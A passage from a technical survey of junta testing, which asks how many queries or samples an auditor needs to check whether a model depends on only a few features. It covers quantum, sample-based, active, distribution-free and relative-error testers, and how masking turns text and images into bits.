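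The same draws can be used to assess many candidate sets. For any set T, the share of drawn sets that contain a feature outside T estimates twice the re-randomisation disagreement of the features outside T. The tester first uses the draws to reduce the n features to O(k²) candidates, then looks for k of them that leave little disagreement. The thresholds must be well apart because the disagreement determines the distance only to within a constant factor. Bao and colleagues also give a version that uses only single-qubit operations. It would be easier to run on current hardware, but it requires 6ε1 < ε2.

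At ε1 = 0.01 and ε2 = 0.2, non-adaptive classical testers need 2^Ω(√k) queries, exponentially more than the quantum tester. This does not establish a quantum advantage over adaptive classical testers. Chen and Patel's superpolynomial lower bound for adaptive testers applies only when the thresholds are close together and away from 0 and 1/2, and the quantum tester's guarantee does not cover such thresholds.

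Tal and Yuan proved that for thresholds near 1/2, such as ε1 = 1/2 − 1/k and ε2 = 1/2 − 1/(2k²), a quantum tester needs a number of queries polynomial in k, while any classical tester, even an adaptive one, needs k^Ω(log k). For k = 20, the tester must distinguish models that some 20-feature rule predicts at least 55% of the time from models that no such rule predicts more than about 50.1% of the time. Neither kind of model has a sparse explanation that an auditor would find useful.

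Tal and Yuan's proof needs near-sparse functions with much higher correlation than fixing a product can give. If all the outputs in a group were biased towards the same random bit, a tester could notice that changing a secret feature alters the output slightly less than half the time. They instead place the shared bit only on the codewords of an error-correcting code, which is a set of inputs that all differ from one another in many features. Outputs on neighbouring inputs then remain independent, and a tester can detect the correlation only by comparing widely separated inputs.

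Quantum queries help less in exact testing. Bao, Gao and Yao (2026) proved in *Optimal Quantum Junta Testing* that the number of quantum queries needed is proportional to √(k/ε), roughly the square root of the classical number.

All these testers need quantum access to the model, which means running it as a quantum circuit on superpositions of inputs. An auditor who can only submit ordinary inputs and read the outputs cannot use them. The tolerant testers also reduce only the number of queries, because searching for the best k features still takes time exponential in k.

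## How many examples are needed when inputs cannot be chosen?

An auditor may have only a log of a model's past decisions and be unable to submit new inputs. The testers described so far cannot work from such a log, because they compare inputs built to agree on some features and differ on others, and a log contains such pairs only by chance. As a result, confirming that a model depends on only a few features takes as many samples as finding those features.

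### Ruling out sets of features

Suppose two applicants have the same income band and employment status, but the model approved one and refused the other. The model must then depend on something besides those two features. In general, if two samples agree on a set of features but have different outputs, the model does not depend on that set alone.

The obvious tester checks every set of k features for such a conflict. It accepts if at least one set has no conflict and rejects otherwise. For example, suppose a model with four features computes "feature 1 AND feature 2", and the tester has three samples and k = 2.

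| Sample | Features 1 to 4 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| B | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 |
| C | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0 |

A and B agree on features 1, 3 and 4, so they rule out {1, 3}, {1, 4} and {3, 4}. A and C agree on features 2, 3 and 4, so they also rule out {2, 3} and {2, 4}. Only {1, 2} survives, so the tester accepts. The same procedure also selects features if it returns a surviving set.

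A k-junta always passes, because the features it depends on never produce a conflict. The tester can err only by accepting a model that is far from every k-junta, which happens when there are too few samples to rule out every set of k features.

Beretta, Harms and Koch (2025), in *Testing Juntas Optimally with Samples*, proved that no other method needs fewer samples by more than a constant factor, even if it may sometimes reject a true k-junta. Up to that factor, testing and feature selection both need

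(1/ε) · (√(2^k · log C(n,k)) + log C(n,k))

samples, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of n. This many samples are enough for any input distribution, and the tester doesn't need to know the distribution. But distance is then measured on inputs like those in the log. If two features always have the same value there, the samples cannot show which one the model uses, and feature selection may return either.

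### Where the two terms come from

The square root comes from the birthday paradox, in which a group of 23 people has an even chance of including two with the same birthday. Ten features have 1,024 possible settings, so two uniformly random samples match on all ten with probability 1/1,024. But 46 samples form 1,035 pairs, which is enough for one match on average. For 20 features, this takes about 1,450 samples, although there are about a million settings.

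*On Active and Passive Testing* (Alon, Hod and Weinstein, 2013) shows that the number of samples must grow at least like 2^(k/2), even if the auditor already knows which k features to check. Unless two samples agree on all k features, the outputs of a random function of those features look the same as coin flips. With fewer than 2^(k/2)/2 samples, the probability that any two agree is at most 1/8.

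Two samples that match on a set S of k features are useful only if their outputs differ. Suppose the best rule based on S is wrong on an ε fraction of inputs, and call these inputs exceptions. Beretta and colleagues divide the samples into two halves. A sample in the second half produces a conflict if it has the same setting of S as an exception in the first half and has the more common output for that setting. With more samples, the exceptions in the first half cover more settings and the second half has more chances to match one, so the expected number of conflicts grows with the square of the number of samples. About √(2^k)/ε samples are enough to rule out a single set.

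The tester has to rule out all the wrong sets at once. By the union bound, the chance that it fails to rule out at least one is at most the sum of the chances for each set, so it is enough to make each chance much smaller than 1/C(n,k). Because the expected number of conflicts grows with the square of the number of samples, making the chances this small multiplies the number of samples by only √(log C(n,k)).

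The term outside the square root covers the case where the samples contain no exceptions. A wrong set of features then cannot be ruled out, however many pairs match. With m samples, the probability of this is (1 − ε)^m, or about e^(−εm), which falls below 1/C(n,k) only when m exceeds log C(n,k)/ε.

For n = 1,000 and k = 10, there are about 2.6 × 10^23 sets, and the natural logarithm of this number is 53.9. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives

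10 · (√(1,024 · 53.9) + 53.9) = 10 · (235 + 54) ≈ 2,900 samples.

The table shows the results for other values of k, taking the constant factor as 1. For comparison, it also gives the number of samples needed to learn the whole rule, (1/ε) · (2^k + log C(n,k)).

| k | Testing or feature selection | Learning the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 610 | 620 |
| 10 | 2,900 | 11,000 |
| 20 | 101,000 | 10 million |
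| 30 | 3.8 million | 11 billion |

At k = 5, testing needs almost as many samples as learning, because most of the difficulty is in finding the features. Testing needs far fewer samples only when learning the table of 2^k answers is the larger part of the work. The constant factor could change all these figures considerably. With the explicit constants in Beretta and colleagues' proof and an error probability of 1/4, the guarantee requires about 125,000 samples at k = 10 and 2.4 million at k = 20. These constants keep the proof simple, and the procedure may well need fewer samples in practice.

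### Why no tester can use fewer samples

Before 2025, the known bounds for uniform inputs were far apart. Alon and colleagues had shown that the number of samples needed is between about 2^(k/2) + k log n and 2^k + k log n.

A rough calculation shows why the logarithm belongs inside the square root. Suppose a model has 1,000 features and its outputs are coin flips, so that it is far from every 10-junta. With 400 samples, about 78 pairs match on any given set of ten features. The set fits the data if the outputs agree in every one of these pairs, which happens with probability roughly 2^-78. But there are about 2^78 sets to choose from, so we can expect at least one to fit by chance. For k = 20, the same is true with about 17,000 samples.

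This calculation applies only to the obvious tester. To cover every tester, Beretta and colleagues treat each possible k-junta as a ball and each possible list of outputs on the m samples as a bin. There are 2^m bins, and each junta lands in the bin that matches its outputs. If the balls are spread almost evenly over the bins, a randomly chosen junta's outputs look like coin flips, so no tester can distinguish it from a random function.

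The proof has to show that two randomly chosen juntas land in the same bin with probability only slightly above 1/2^m. XORs of k features are the simplest case. Two different XORs agree on each random input with probability 1/2, so they land in the same bin with probability exactly 1/2^m. The XORs spread evenly as long as they far outnumber the bins, which gives the log C(n,k) term.

Beretta and colleagues get the square-root term by using all functions of k features that output 0 and 1 equally often. Two of these functions are more likely to land in the same bin if they share many features, but few pairs do. With n = 1,000 and k = 10, about 90% of pairs of feature sets have no feature in common. Most of the proof shows that large overlaps are rare enough to offset the extra collisions they cause.

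This argument works for uniform inputs and a fixed ε. The factor 1/ε comes from input distributions where most samples are uninformative. For example, a model might output 0 unless one rare feature is on, in which case it follows a complicated rule. If that feature is on in 1% of samples, the tester needs about 100 times as many samples to collect the same evidence about the rule.

### The time needed to check every set

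At a million sets per second, checking every set of three features out of 1,000 takes less than three minutes. Sets of five take about three months, and sets of ten take about 8 billion years. An auditor could therefore have enough samples to determine which ten features are relevant and still be unable to find them by checking every set.

Faster methods exist for uniform inputs. Beretta and colleagues cite a 2015 algorithm that learns k-juntas in about n^(0.6k) steps. For n = 1,000 and k = 10, this is 10^18 steps, much less than the number of possible 10-feature sets but still about 30,000 years of work at a million steps per second. They also point out that earlier work makes a comparable saving unlikely for testers that must handle every input distribution. If the strong exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about the difficulty of solving logic puzzles with many variables, is true,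 no such tester can run in time n^(k−γ) for any constant γ > 0. For a fixed ε, both cases need the same number of samples up to a constant factor, so only the computation time differs.

### Allowing for exceptions

The obvious tester rules out a set of features after a single conflict, so it has the same weakness as the exact testers that choose their inputs. In the running example, x1 predicts 15/16 of the outputs, but 100 samples contain about six exceptions, so the tester will almost certainly rule out {x1}.

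A tolerant tester has to measure how common exceptions are, but matching pairs reveal only the re-randomisation disagreement, which does not determine the distance. Suppose an auditor knows which k features to check and wants to distinguish two kinds of model:

- In the first, 10% of the inputs in every setting of the k features are exceptions, so the distance is 0.1.
- In the second, 36% of the settings have exceptions on half their inputs and the others have none, so the distance is 0.18.

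In both models, the more common answer in each setting is chosen at random. Two samples from the same setting have different outputs 18% of the time, and three all agree 73% of the time, in either model. The models first differ at four samples, which all agree about 66% of the time in the first model and 69% in the second. For k = 20, it takes about 70,000 uniformly random samples before any setting is likely to contain four.

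Beretta and colleagues extended this idea to models that look the same until some setting contains more samples. For any λ > 0, they found constant thresholds ε1 < ε2 for which a tolerant tester needs at least about 2^((1−λ)k) + log C(n,k) samples. Tolerant testing would then need almost as many samples as learning the rule. The theorem does not specify the thresholds, and the example suggests they must be close together. If ε2 is more than twice ε1, the disagreement alone is enough to distinguish the models.

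The tolerant bound is also best treated as provisional. It appears in the May 2025 version, but the July 2025 version, retitled *Feature Selection and Junta Testing are Statistically Equivalent*, omits it without explanation. The omission does not show that the proof is wrong. If the bound holds, choosing inputs makes a large difference to tolerant testing too, since according to Tal and Yuan the best non-adaptive tester needs 2^Õ(√k) queries for a fixed gap.

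### Choosing which inputs to label

A third arrangement falls between a fixed log and a free choice of inputs. The tester sees many real inputs without their outputs and chooses which ones to have labelled. For example, a lender might agree to run its model on past applications but not on invented ones. Balcan, Blais and colleagues called this active testing in *Active Property Testing* (2012). They intended it for problems where inputs are plentiful but labels are expensive, and where an invented input may have no meaningful label. Many programs represent a document as a list of word counts, for instance, and altered counts may not correspond to any text that a person could classify. In active testing, the pool of unlabelled inputs is a random sample from the input distribution, and its size is at most polynomial in n.

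Balcan and colleagues proved that a tester limited to a pool of random inputs needs a number of labels at least proportional to log n to test whether a model copies a single one of its n features. A tester that can choose any input needs only a constant number for a fixed ε. To see why choosing from the pool doesn't help, suppose there are a million features and the tester chooses ten inputs. Each feature shows one of 1,024 possible ten-bit patterns across these inputs, so nearly 1,000 features share each pattern. About the same number of features would explain any outputs the tester observes, so the outputs provide almost no evidence that the model copies a feature. Balcan and colleagues showed that, when n is large enough, this is very likely to hold for every choice of inputs from the pool if the number of labels is below ½ log n.

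Alon and colleagues extended the bound to k-juntas, showing that testing for them takes at least about k log n labels when k is small compared with log n. They also proved that this many labels are enough for models that XOR exactly k features, even when the tester cannot choose among the inputs. For these models, choosing inputs therefore reduces the number of labels needed by at most a constant factor.

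Choosing from a pool helps more when the pool contains the pairs of inputs the tester needs to compare. Balcan and colleagues give the example of testing whether a model with one numerical input outputs yes on at most d separate intervals. Learning the intervals takes a number of labels proportional to d, and testing with random samples takes about √d labels. An active tester needs only about 1/ε⁴ labels, however large d is, because it can pick pairs of inputs that are close together and check how often their outputs differ.

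When inputs have many features, a random pool contains no pairs that differ in only a few of them. In a pool of a million random inputs with 1,000 features each, even the two most similar inputs differ in about 390 features. The binary search used by earlier testers needs closer pairs, so it cannot run on such a pool.

An auditor who already suspects a particular set of features has an easier task. If the set has 20 features, a pool of 10,000 uniformly random inputs contains about 48 pairs that match on all of them. The auditor needs labels for only these 96 or so inputs. If the best rule using only those 20 features errs on at least 10% of inputs, at least one pair will almost certainly have different outputs.

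Being able to choose inputs gives the same advantage when there is no suspected set of features. With n = 1,000, k = 20 and ε = 0.1, the search without blocks described earlier needs about 1,500 queries on uniform inputs, compared with roughly 101,000 labelled samples when inputs cannot be chosen. Because the search uses binary search, it also doesn't have to check 10^41 sets.

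## Can a verdict be trusted when the inputs are not uniform?

Real inputs are rarely independent fair coin flips. In a lender's records, some features are on for almost every applicant, others are correlated, and many combinations never occur. A model's distance from the nearest k-junta is an average over inputs, so it can be very different under a different input distribution.

### How the inputs change the distance

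In the running example, f(x) = x1 XOR (x2 AND x3 AND x4 AND x5), suppose that in real data features 2 to 5 are always equal, and that x1 and x2 are independent and each on half the time. The model then computes x1 XOR x2. On uniform inputs, x1 alone predicts 94% of the outputs, and adding x2 does not improve the prediction. On the real data, x1 alone predicts no better than chance, but x1 and x2 together predict every output.

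The distance can also change when the features are independent but some are on in more or fewer than half of inputs. Suppose features 2 to 5 are each on in 90% of inputs. Then all four are on in 66% of inputs, and the best rule on x1 alone gives the opposite of x1. The table shows the distance to the nearest k-junta on all three kinds of data.

| k | Uniform inputs | Features 2 to 5 independent, each on 90% of the time | Features 2 to 5 always equal |
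|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.063 | 0.344 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.063 | 0.244 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.063 | 0.154 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.073 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A tolerant tester with k = 1 and thresholds 0.1 and 0.2 must accept the model on uniform inputs and reject it on the other two kinds of data. An exact tester for uniform inputs with k = 2 and ε = 0.05 must reject the model, even though two features determine every output on data where features 2 to 5 are equal.

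The effect can be even larger. Suppose a model computes x1 XOR the parity of 19 other features, where the parity is 1 if an odd number of them are on. On uniform inputs, this model is at distance 1/2 from every 19-junta. But if real data always has an even number of these 19 features on, perhaps because the last one is a check bit computed from the other 18, the parity is always 0 and the model outputs x1. An auditor might not notice this pattern, because any 18 of the 19 features can still behave like independent fair coin flips.

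*Near-Linear Regimes for One-Sided Distribution-Free Junta Testing* (Zhang, 2019) notes that whether a function is a k-junta does not depend on the input distribution, but its distance from the k-juntas does. A k-junta therefore depends on at most k features whatever the data, while a model that is far from every k-junta on uniform inputs may not be far on real ones.

Two distributions can give very different distances only if the distributions are very different. If the probability of every set of inputs differs by at most δ between them, the distances also differ by at most δ. In the example with equal features, δ is 7/8, because features 2 to 5 are all equal with probability only 1/8 under the uniform distribution.

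### Independent features

Blais's 2009 tester also covers product distributions, where the features are independent but need not be on half the time. It only has to redraw each feature with its own frequency. If the auditor knows how often each feature is on, the tester can generate its own inputs. Otherwise, it can copy features from one real input into another, because when features are independent, the resulting hybrid follows the same distribution as the real inputs.

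This method fails when features are correlated, because copying features from one real input into another can create an input that never occurs in the data. For example, if features 2 to 5 are always equal, copying only features 2 and 3 can turn on two of the four and leave the others off. To redraw features realistically, the tester would need a second real input that matches the first on every feature it has already found, and such matches are rare.

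### Testing with an unknown distribution

A distribution-free tester must work for any unknown input distribution. It can draw real inputs with their outputs and query the model on any input it chooses. It must accept any k-junta with probability at least 2/3, and reject with at least the same probability any function that differs from every k-junta on at least an ε fraction of real inputs. The tester thus measures distance on real inputs, but it may query inputs that never occur in practice.

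The simplest tester in *Distribution-free Junta Testing* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2018) adapts the search without blocks. In each round, it draws a real input and flips each undiscovered feature with probability 1/2. If the output changes, binary search finds another relevant feature. As before, the tester rejects once it has found k + 1 relevant features, and it accepts if it has not rejected after 8(k + 1)/ε rounds.

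Flipping each unfound feature with probability 1/2 has the same effect as replacing it with a fair coin flip. If the model is ε-far from every k-junta on real inputs, and the tester has found at most k features, each round changes the output with probability at least ε. *Almost Optimal Distribution-free Junta Testing* (Bshouty, 2019) gives a short proof. Suppose the tester used the same preset values for the unfound features in every round. The output of the second query would then depend only on the found features, so it would be a k-junta and would differ from the model's output on at least an ε fraction of real inputs. This holds for any preset values, so it also holds for random ones.

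In the running example with k = 1 and features 2 to 5 always equal, suppose the tester has already found x1. If the four features are off, flipping turns them all on with probability 1/16. If they are on, flipping turns at least one off with probability 15/16. The output therefore changes in half of all rounds, and the tester soon finds a second feature and rejects.

This tester needs O(k/ε + k log n) samples and queries. For n = 1,000, k = 20 and ε = 0.1, it uses at most about 3,600 in total, far fewer than an auditor who cannot choose inputs would need.

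### Removing the dependence on n

The log n again comes from the binary searches, but grouping features into random blocks no longer removes it so easily. On uniform inputs, the other blocks still change the output often enough when the tester holds every feature in the found blocks fixed. The proof of this does not apply to real inputs with uniformly redrawn features.

In Zhang's example of what can go wrong, the only real input has all its features off, and the model's output changes only if features 2 and 3 are both on. Redrawing either feature alone never changes the output, but redrawing both changes it a quarter of the time. This cannot happen on uniform inputs, and Blais and colleagues' trade-off tester relies on that.

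Chen and colleagues solve the problem by holding only one feature fixed in each found block, without learning which one it is. Each found block comes with two inputs that differ only inside the block but give different outputs. Fixing the features outside the block at the values in those inputs leaves a smaller function of the block's own features. If this smaller function nearly always copies one hidden feature or its opposite, the tester can proceed as follows:

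1. Split each found block at random into two parts. Flip one part in the smaller function. If the output changes, the hidden feature is in that part, and otherwise it is in the other.
2. Collect the parts without hidden features, and add a random selection of the features outside the found blocks.
3. Flip all the collected features in a real input and compare the outputs.

As in the simple tester, the collected features are a random selection from the features that are not hidden, so the output again changes often enough if the model is far from sparse. When the output changes, the tester searches among the collected groups, of which there are at most k + 1. It finds either a new block or a second relevant part of an old block, in which case it splits the old block in two. If a block's smaller function does not behave like a single feature, the tester can split that block using uniformly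 random queries. Each of these steps adds a block, and the tester rejects when it has k + 1 blocks.

This takes Õ(k²)/ε queries, because the tester may have to locate k hidden features in each of about k/ε rounds. Bshouty reduced this to O((k/ε) log(k/ε)) by locating the hidden features only in a final stage. His tester first looks for relevant blocks by setting all the features outside the found blocks to 0, which does not require the hidden features' locations. It stops when real inputs keep giving the same output after this change. It then checks that each block acts through a single feature. It needs the locations only for the final 5.4/ε or so rounds. For fixed ε, the number of queries matches Sağlam's lower bound of k log k up to a constant factor.

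Bshouty's tester can reject a k-junta if two relevant features fall into the same block. He uses 2k² blocks, which keeps the probability of this below 1/4. Zhang's tester never rejects a k-junta and needs O(k² log(k + 1) + k/ε) queries. Like Bshouty and Haddad's method, it reads the hidden features in a few random selections and XORs these selections to produce the rest.

At realistic sizes, the simple tester, whose query count depends on n, needs fewer queries than Bshouty's tester, which removes that dependence. For k = 20 and ε = 0.1, the simple tester needs about 3,800 samples and queries in total, even for a model with a million features. Bshouty's explicit constants allow about 110,000 queries just for locating hidden features in the final stage.

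### Why one batch of queries is not enough

All these testers are adaptive. Chen and colleagues proved that a non-adaptive distribution-free tester needs Ω(2^(k/3)) queries at ε = 1/3, even if it sees the real inputs and their outputs before choosing its queries. On uniform inputs, about k^(3/2) non-adaptive queries are enough. For k = 60, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about a million queries in the distribution-free case and about 465 in the uniform case.

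The proof takes the real inputs to be a random set of about 2^k · log n points. A secret set of k features divides all possible inputs into 2^k sections, one for each setting of those features. In the sparse family, a random table gives each section one output. The other family starts from the same table, but then a coin flip sets the output of each real input. Every input in the same section that differs from that real input in at most 40% of the features gets the same output. No k-feature rule predicts these coin flips well.

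To tell the families apart, a tester needs two inputs from the same section with different outputs. Two real inputs rarely share a section until the tester has drawn about 2^(k/2) of them. If the tester queries an input close to a real one and in the same section, both families give it the same output as the real one. If the tester changes more than 40% of a real input's features, it almost always changes a secret feature, which puts the new input in a different section. For k = 20, the chance of missing all the secret features is about 1 in 27,000.

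An adaptive tester can find secret features by binary search, then hold them fixed while it changes all the others. The tester can then move far from the real input while staying in the section, and in the second family the output changes about half the time when it does.

*Lecture Note on LCSSX's Lower Bounds for Non-Adaptive Distribution-free Property Testing* (Bshouty, 2020) shows that the same proof gives a lower bound close to 2^(k/2) queries when n is much larger than k. A method by Halevy and Kushilevitz uses O(2^k/ε) queries in one batch, so the number of queries needed is exponential in k. An auditor who must submit all queries at once can therefore expect a guarantee for arbitrary data from a practical number of queries only when k is small.

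### Models that are sparse only on real inputs

The distribution-free guarantee requires the tester to accept models that follow a k-feature rule on every possible input and to reject models that are far from every such rule on real inputs. The tester may give either answer for a model that follows a k-feature rule on real inputs but not elsewhere, and auditors may well meet such models.

The running example is such a model when k = 2 and features 2 to 5 are always equal. Suppose the simple tester has found x1 and x2. When it flips a random selection of the other features, the output changes in 7/16 of rounds, so the tester soon finds a third relevant feature and rejects. The model depends on more than two features, but two features explain every decision the lender has made. Similarly, the tester rejects the 20-feature parity model with k = 1, even though that model's output equals x1 on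 all real inputs.

An acceptance is evidence that some k-feature rule matches the model on all but an ε fraction of real inputs. A rejection by the simple tester proves that the model depends on more than k features, but the proof may rely on inputs that never occur in practice.

A stronger tester would also accept every model that is sparse on real inputs. Off-distribution queries cannot provide the evidence it needs, because a model's outputs on those queries need not be related to its outputs on real inputs. If we change any model's output to 0 on every input that never occurs, its distance from sparsity on real inputs stays the same, so the tester must still reach the right verdict, but every off-distribution query now returns 0.

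If the real inputs are scattered randomly among all possible inputs, the tester also has almost no chance of guessing a real input it has not been shown, so only the labelled samples give it information. For a fixed ε, the lower bound that Beretta and colleagues proved for uniform samples therefore applies here too. The tester can still query any input, but it now needs as many samples as it would take to identify the relevant features.

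The same lower bound holds for tolerant distribution-free testing, because a tolerant tester must also accept models at distance zero on real inputs. The query bounds described earlier for tolerant testers are for uniform inputs. *Fast Agnostic Learners in the Plane* (2025) says most property testing research considers this case.

That paper also notes that the route from learning to distance estimates, described earlier, works for any input distribution. For k-juntas, the auditor can test every possible rule on the same labelled samples. With n = 1,000 and k = 10, about 150,000 samples are enough to estimate the error of every ten-feature rule to within 0.05, with probability at least 2/3. The number of samples this method needs grows like 2^k, while the lower bound grows like 2^(k/2). Checking every set of ten features would also be impractical.

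### Testers that can abstain

A tester could also decline to answer when the real inputs do not fit its assumptions. Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Testable Testing*, call this distribution-robust testing. The designer chooses an assumption, such as uniform inputs, and the tester can accept, reject or abstain. For juntas, it must meet three conditions, with a small allowed chance of error:

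- If the model is a k-junta, the tester accepts or abstains.
- If the model is more than ε from every k-junta on real inputs, the tester rejects or abstains.
- If the real inputs satisfy the assumption, the tester does not abstain.

Checking the assumption directly would be impractical, because testing whether n-bit inputs are uniform takes 2^Θ(n) samples. For example, if only a random half of all possible inputs ever occur, the samples look uniform until some start to repeat, which takes about 10^15 samples with 100 features.

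Chen and colleagues instead check whether the assumption affects the verdict. They start with a basic tester that rejects far-from-sparse models on any data but is required to accept k-juntas only when the assumption holds. They run it several times on real inputs and several times on inputs drawn from the assumed distribution. If the two acceptance rates differ by more than a small margin, the robust tester abstains. Otherwise, it gives the majority verdict.

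All three conditions follow from this comparison. If the model is far from sparse on real inputs, the runs on real inputs mostly reject, so the robust tester cannot accept. If the model is a k-junta, the runs on assumed inputs mostly accept, so the robust tester cannot reject. If the real inputs follow the assumed distribution, both sets of runs have the same acceptance rate, so the robust tester does not abstain.

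Suppose the basic tester learns a one-feature rule from uniformly random queries and then compares the rule with the model on fresh inputs. In the running example, the rule might be "copy x1". With ε = 0.3, the basic tester accepts on uniform inputs because the rule is wrong only 1/16 of the time. It rejects on data where features 2 to 5 are always equal, because there the rule is wrong half the time. The robust tester therefore abstains, and the auditor learns that the verdict on uniform inputs does not hold for this data.

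The method also works if we assume only that the features are independent. The tester draws n real inputs and builds a new input from the first feature of the first, the second feature of the second, and so on. If the features are independent, the new input follows the same distribution as the real ones.

Allowing the tester to abstain helps most with properties that take many queries to test on arbitrary data. For example, a distribution-free tester for conjunctions needs about n^(1/3) queries, while a robust tester designed for uniform inputs needs only about 1/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. Abstaining helps little with k-juntas, because adaptive distribution-free testers never abstain and need only slightly more queries than uniform ones.

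Non-adaptive junta testing has more room for improvement, because there the gap between distribution-free and uniform testers is exponential. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem whether a non-adaptive robust tester can work with poly(k) queries. The construction behind the 2018 lower bound suggests that it cannot. The real inputs in that construction are a random set, which a tester that draws few samples cannot distinguish from uniform inputs. Such a tester would have to accept the sparse family in case the inputs were uniform, and it could not distinguish the other family from the sparse one.

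Letting the tester abstain does not help with models that are sparse only on real inputs, because none of the three conditions requires the tester to accept them. The definition also does not limit how often the tester may abstain when the assumption fails, so the tester might never give a verdict on correlated data.

### Models that rarely output 1

Suppose a fraud detector flags one in a million possible inputs. The constant rule "never fraud" agrees with it on all the others, so a tester for uniform inputs with ε = 0.01 may accept the detector as a k-junta for any k, even if it flags fraud using a complicated rule on hundreds of features.

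Relative-error testing measures distance on the scale of the alarms instead. The relative distance from a model f to a rule g is

(number of inputs where f and g disagree) / (number of inputs where f outputs 1).

The rule "never fraud" is now at distance 1. A rule that misses a tenth of the alarms and adds the same number of false ones is at distance 0.2. Since random queries would almost never trigger an alarm, the tester can also sample uniformly from the inputs on which the model outputs 1.

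*Testing Juntas and Junta Subclasses with Relative Error* (Chen, Pires and colleagues, 2025) gives a tester for k-juntas that uses O((k/ε) log(k/ε)) queries and samples. A simpler approach is to run an ordinary tester with ε made 2^k times smaller, which takes about 2^k/ε queries. This works because a k-junta that is not always 0 outputs 1 on at least a 2^-k fraction of inputs. For k = 20 and ε = 0.1, the simpler approach takes about 10 million queries, while the formula for the new tester gives about 1,000 before constants.

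The same fact limits how few features a model with rare alarms can depend on. Any ten-feature rule that ever outputs 1 does so on at least one input in 1,024, so the fraud detector would flag almost none of the inputs that the rule flags. A rule needs at least 20 features to come within relative distance 0.1 of the detector.

Relative-error testing differs from distribution-free testing on the model's alarms because relative distance also counts a proposed rule's false alarms, which are inputs that the rule flags but the model does not. On the model's alarms alone, the rule "always fraud" would agree with the model perfectly. To account for false alarms, the tester for subclasses of juntas, such as small decision trees, first discards candidate rules that miss sampled alarms. It then takes the remaining rule that outputs 1 on the fewest inputs and checks it against the model.

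*DNF formulas are efficiently testable with relative error* (Chen, Pires and colleagues, 2026) extends the same team's method to rules that output 1 if any of s conditions holds, where each condition may involve many features. The number of queries is polynomial in s and 1/ε and does not depend on n. The paper suggests fault detection as an application, because faults are rare but important. To use either tester, an auditor would have to sample uniformly from all possible inputs that trigger an alarm. A log of real transactions that the detector flagged is not a uniform sample, so the guarantee does not cover it.

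## Do a tester's queries resemble the inputs real models receive?

Junta testers require each input to be a row of bits that they can set freely. Some tabular data already has this form. For text and images, an auditor has to decide what the bits stand for, and the resulting queries are often unlike anything the model receives in use. Researchers who explain model outputs by removing parts of the input face the same problem, and they disagree about how much such queries reveal about the model.

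### Turning an input into bits

A yes-or-no column in a table is already a bit. An auditor can turn a column with ten categories into ten bits, one for each category, but every real record has exactly one of them on. Only 10 of the 1,024 settings can occur, so a tester that sets these bits at random produces an impossible record 99% of the time. It is better to treat the column as one feature with ten values, which Blais's 2009 tester allows. To represent a number such as income as one bit, the auditor has to choose two values to submit, one for each setting.

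With text, the tester usually starts from one text and gives each word a bit, which is 1 if the word stays and 0 if a mask replaces it. *SPEX* (2025), which presents a method for explaining language models' outputs, uses the example "Her acting never fails to impress", whose six words give 64 possible maskings. The tester studies a new function that takes six bits, builds the masked sentence and returns the model's answer, such as "positive" or "negative".

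The same coding works for larger units, such as whole documents or patches of an image. *ProxySPEX* (2025), which describes a related method that needs fewer calls to the model, does not fix the size of the units. Unit size affects k. If an image has 196 patches and a dog covers 12 of them, a classifier that uses only those 12 patches may depend on 12 features, or on one if the auditor groups them into one unit.

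Testing a model on maskings of one review also supports a narrower conclusion than testing a model on tabular data. If a credit model is a k-junta, the same k features determine its output for every possible applicant. If a model's output on maskings of a review is a k-junta, then k words determine the output for all maskings of that review. Different words may matter in another review, or in the same review if someone swaps words instead of masking them. Moreover, only the unmasked review is a text that somebody wrote. If the auditor measured distance on that text alone, every model would be at distance zero from a constant rule, because some constant always matches a single output.

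### The filler is part of the function

When a bit is 0, something must replace the missing word or patch. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, 2020) shows that 26 explanation methods all work by removing features and differ in three respects, including how they remove them.

In the example sentence, deleting "never" leaves "Her acting fails to impress", and a sensible classifier would switch from positive to negative. Replacing "never" with the filler "rarely" keeps the sentence positive. The function defined by deletion therefore depends on the third word, but the function defined by this filler may not, even though both use the same classifier and sentence.

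A filler can also make a feature look irrelevant if it happens to match the feature's original value. A black patch changes nothing where the image is already black, as it is in parts of many brain scans. Similarly, replacing a patient's age with the average age in a table changes nothing if the patient is of average age. A tester would correctly report that these bits don't matter, but a different patch or age might still change the model's output a lot.

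Deleting words shortens the text and moves the later words to new positions. According to *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), many programs therefore replace words with a standard token, which keeps the length stable. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) discusses soft masking, a gentler approach that zeroes out random parts of the list of numbers representing each word inside the model. An auditor who can only submit text cannot use soft masking because it requires changing those internal numbers.

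### How much of the text survives?

A tester for uniform inputs masks each word with probability 1/2, so in practice it never queries the model on a nearly intact text of 100 words. Between 40 and 60 of the words remain in 96% of queries. At least 90 remain with probability about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, so at a billion queries a second, the first such query would take about two years on average.

If the tester keeps each word with probability 0.9, at least 90 words remain in 58% of queries and at least 80 remain in 99.9%. The tester can reach very different verdicts at the two keep rates. As an example, the table shows the distance from the nearest k-junta for a model that answers yes only if all five words of some key phrase remain.

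| k | Words kept with probability 1/2 | Words kept with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.031 | 0.410 |
| 1 | 0.031 | 0.310 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.220 |
| 3 | 0.031 | 0.139 |
| 4 | 0.031 | 0.066 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

If a model answers yes only when all five words of a phrase are present, and a tester keeps each word of the original text with probability 1/2, the full phrase survives in only one query in 32. The rule "always no" is then right 97% of the time. A tolerant tester could therefore accept the model as nearly constant, even though that rule is wrong on the original text, which contains the full phrase and is the only input a person wrote.

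The opposite error is also possible. Suppose a model outputs yes exactly when more than half of the words remain, regardless of which ones. At a keep rate of 1/2, the model is at distance about 0.4 from every 10-junta. At a keep rate of 0.9, it outputs yes on almost every query, so it looks constant.

Blais's exact tester works at any keep rate, but the tolerant testers with the best bounds assume uniform bits, which means a keep rate of 0.5. Even a keep rate of 0.9 doesn't make the queries natural, because only about one in 38,000 leaves all 100 words in place. Almost every answer still depends on how the model responds to the filler.

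### Experiments with altered inputs

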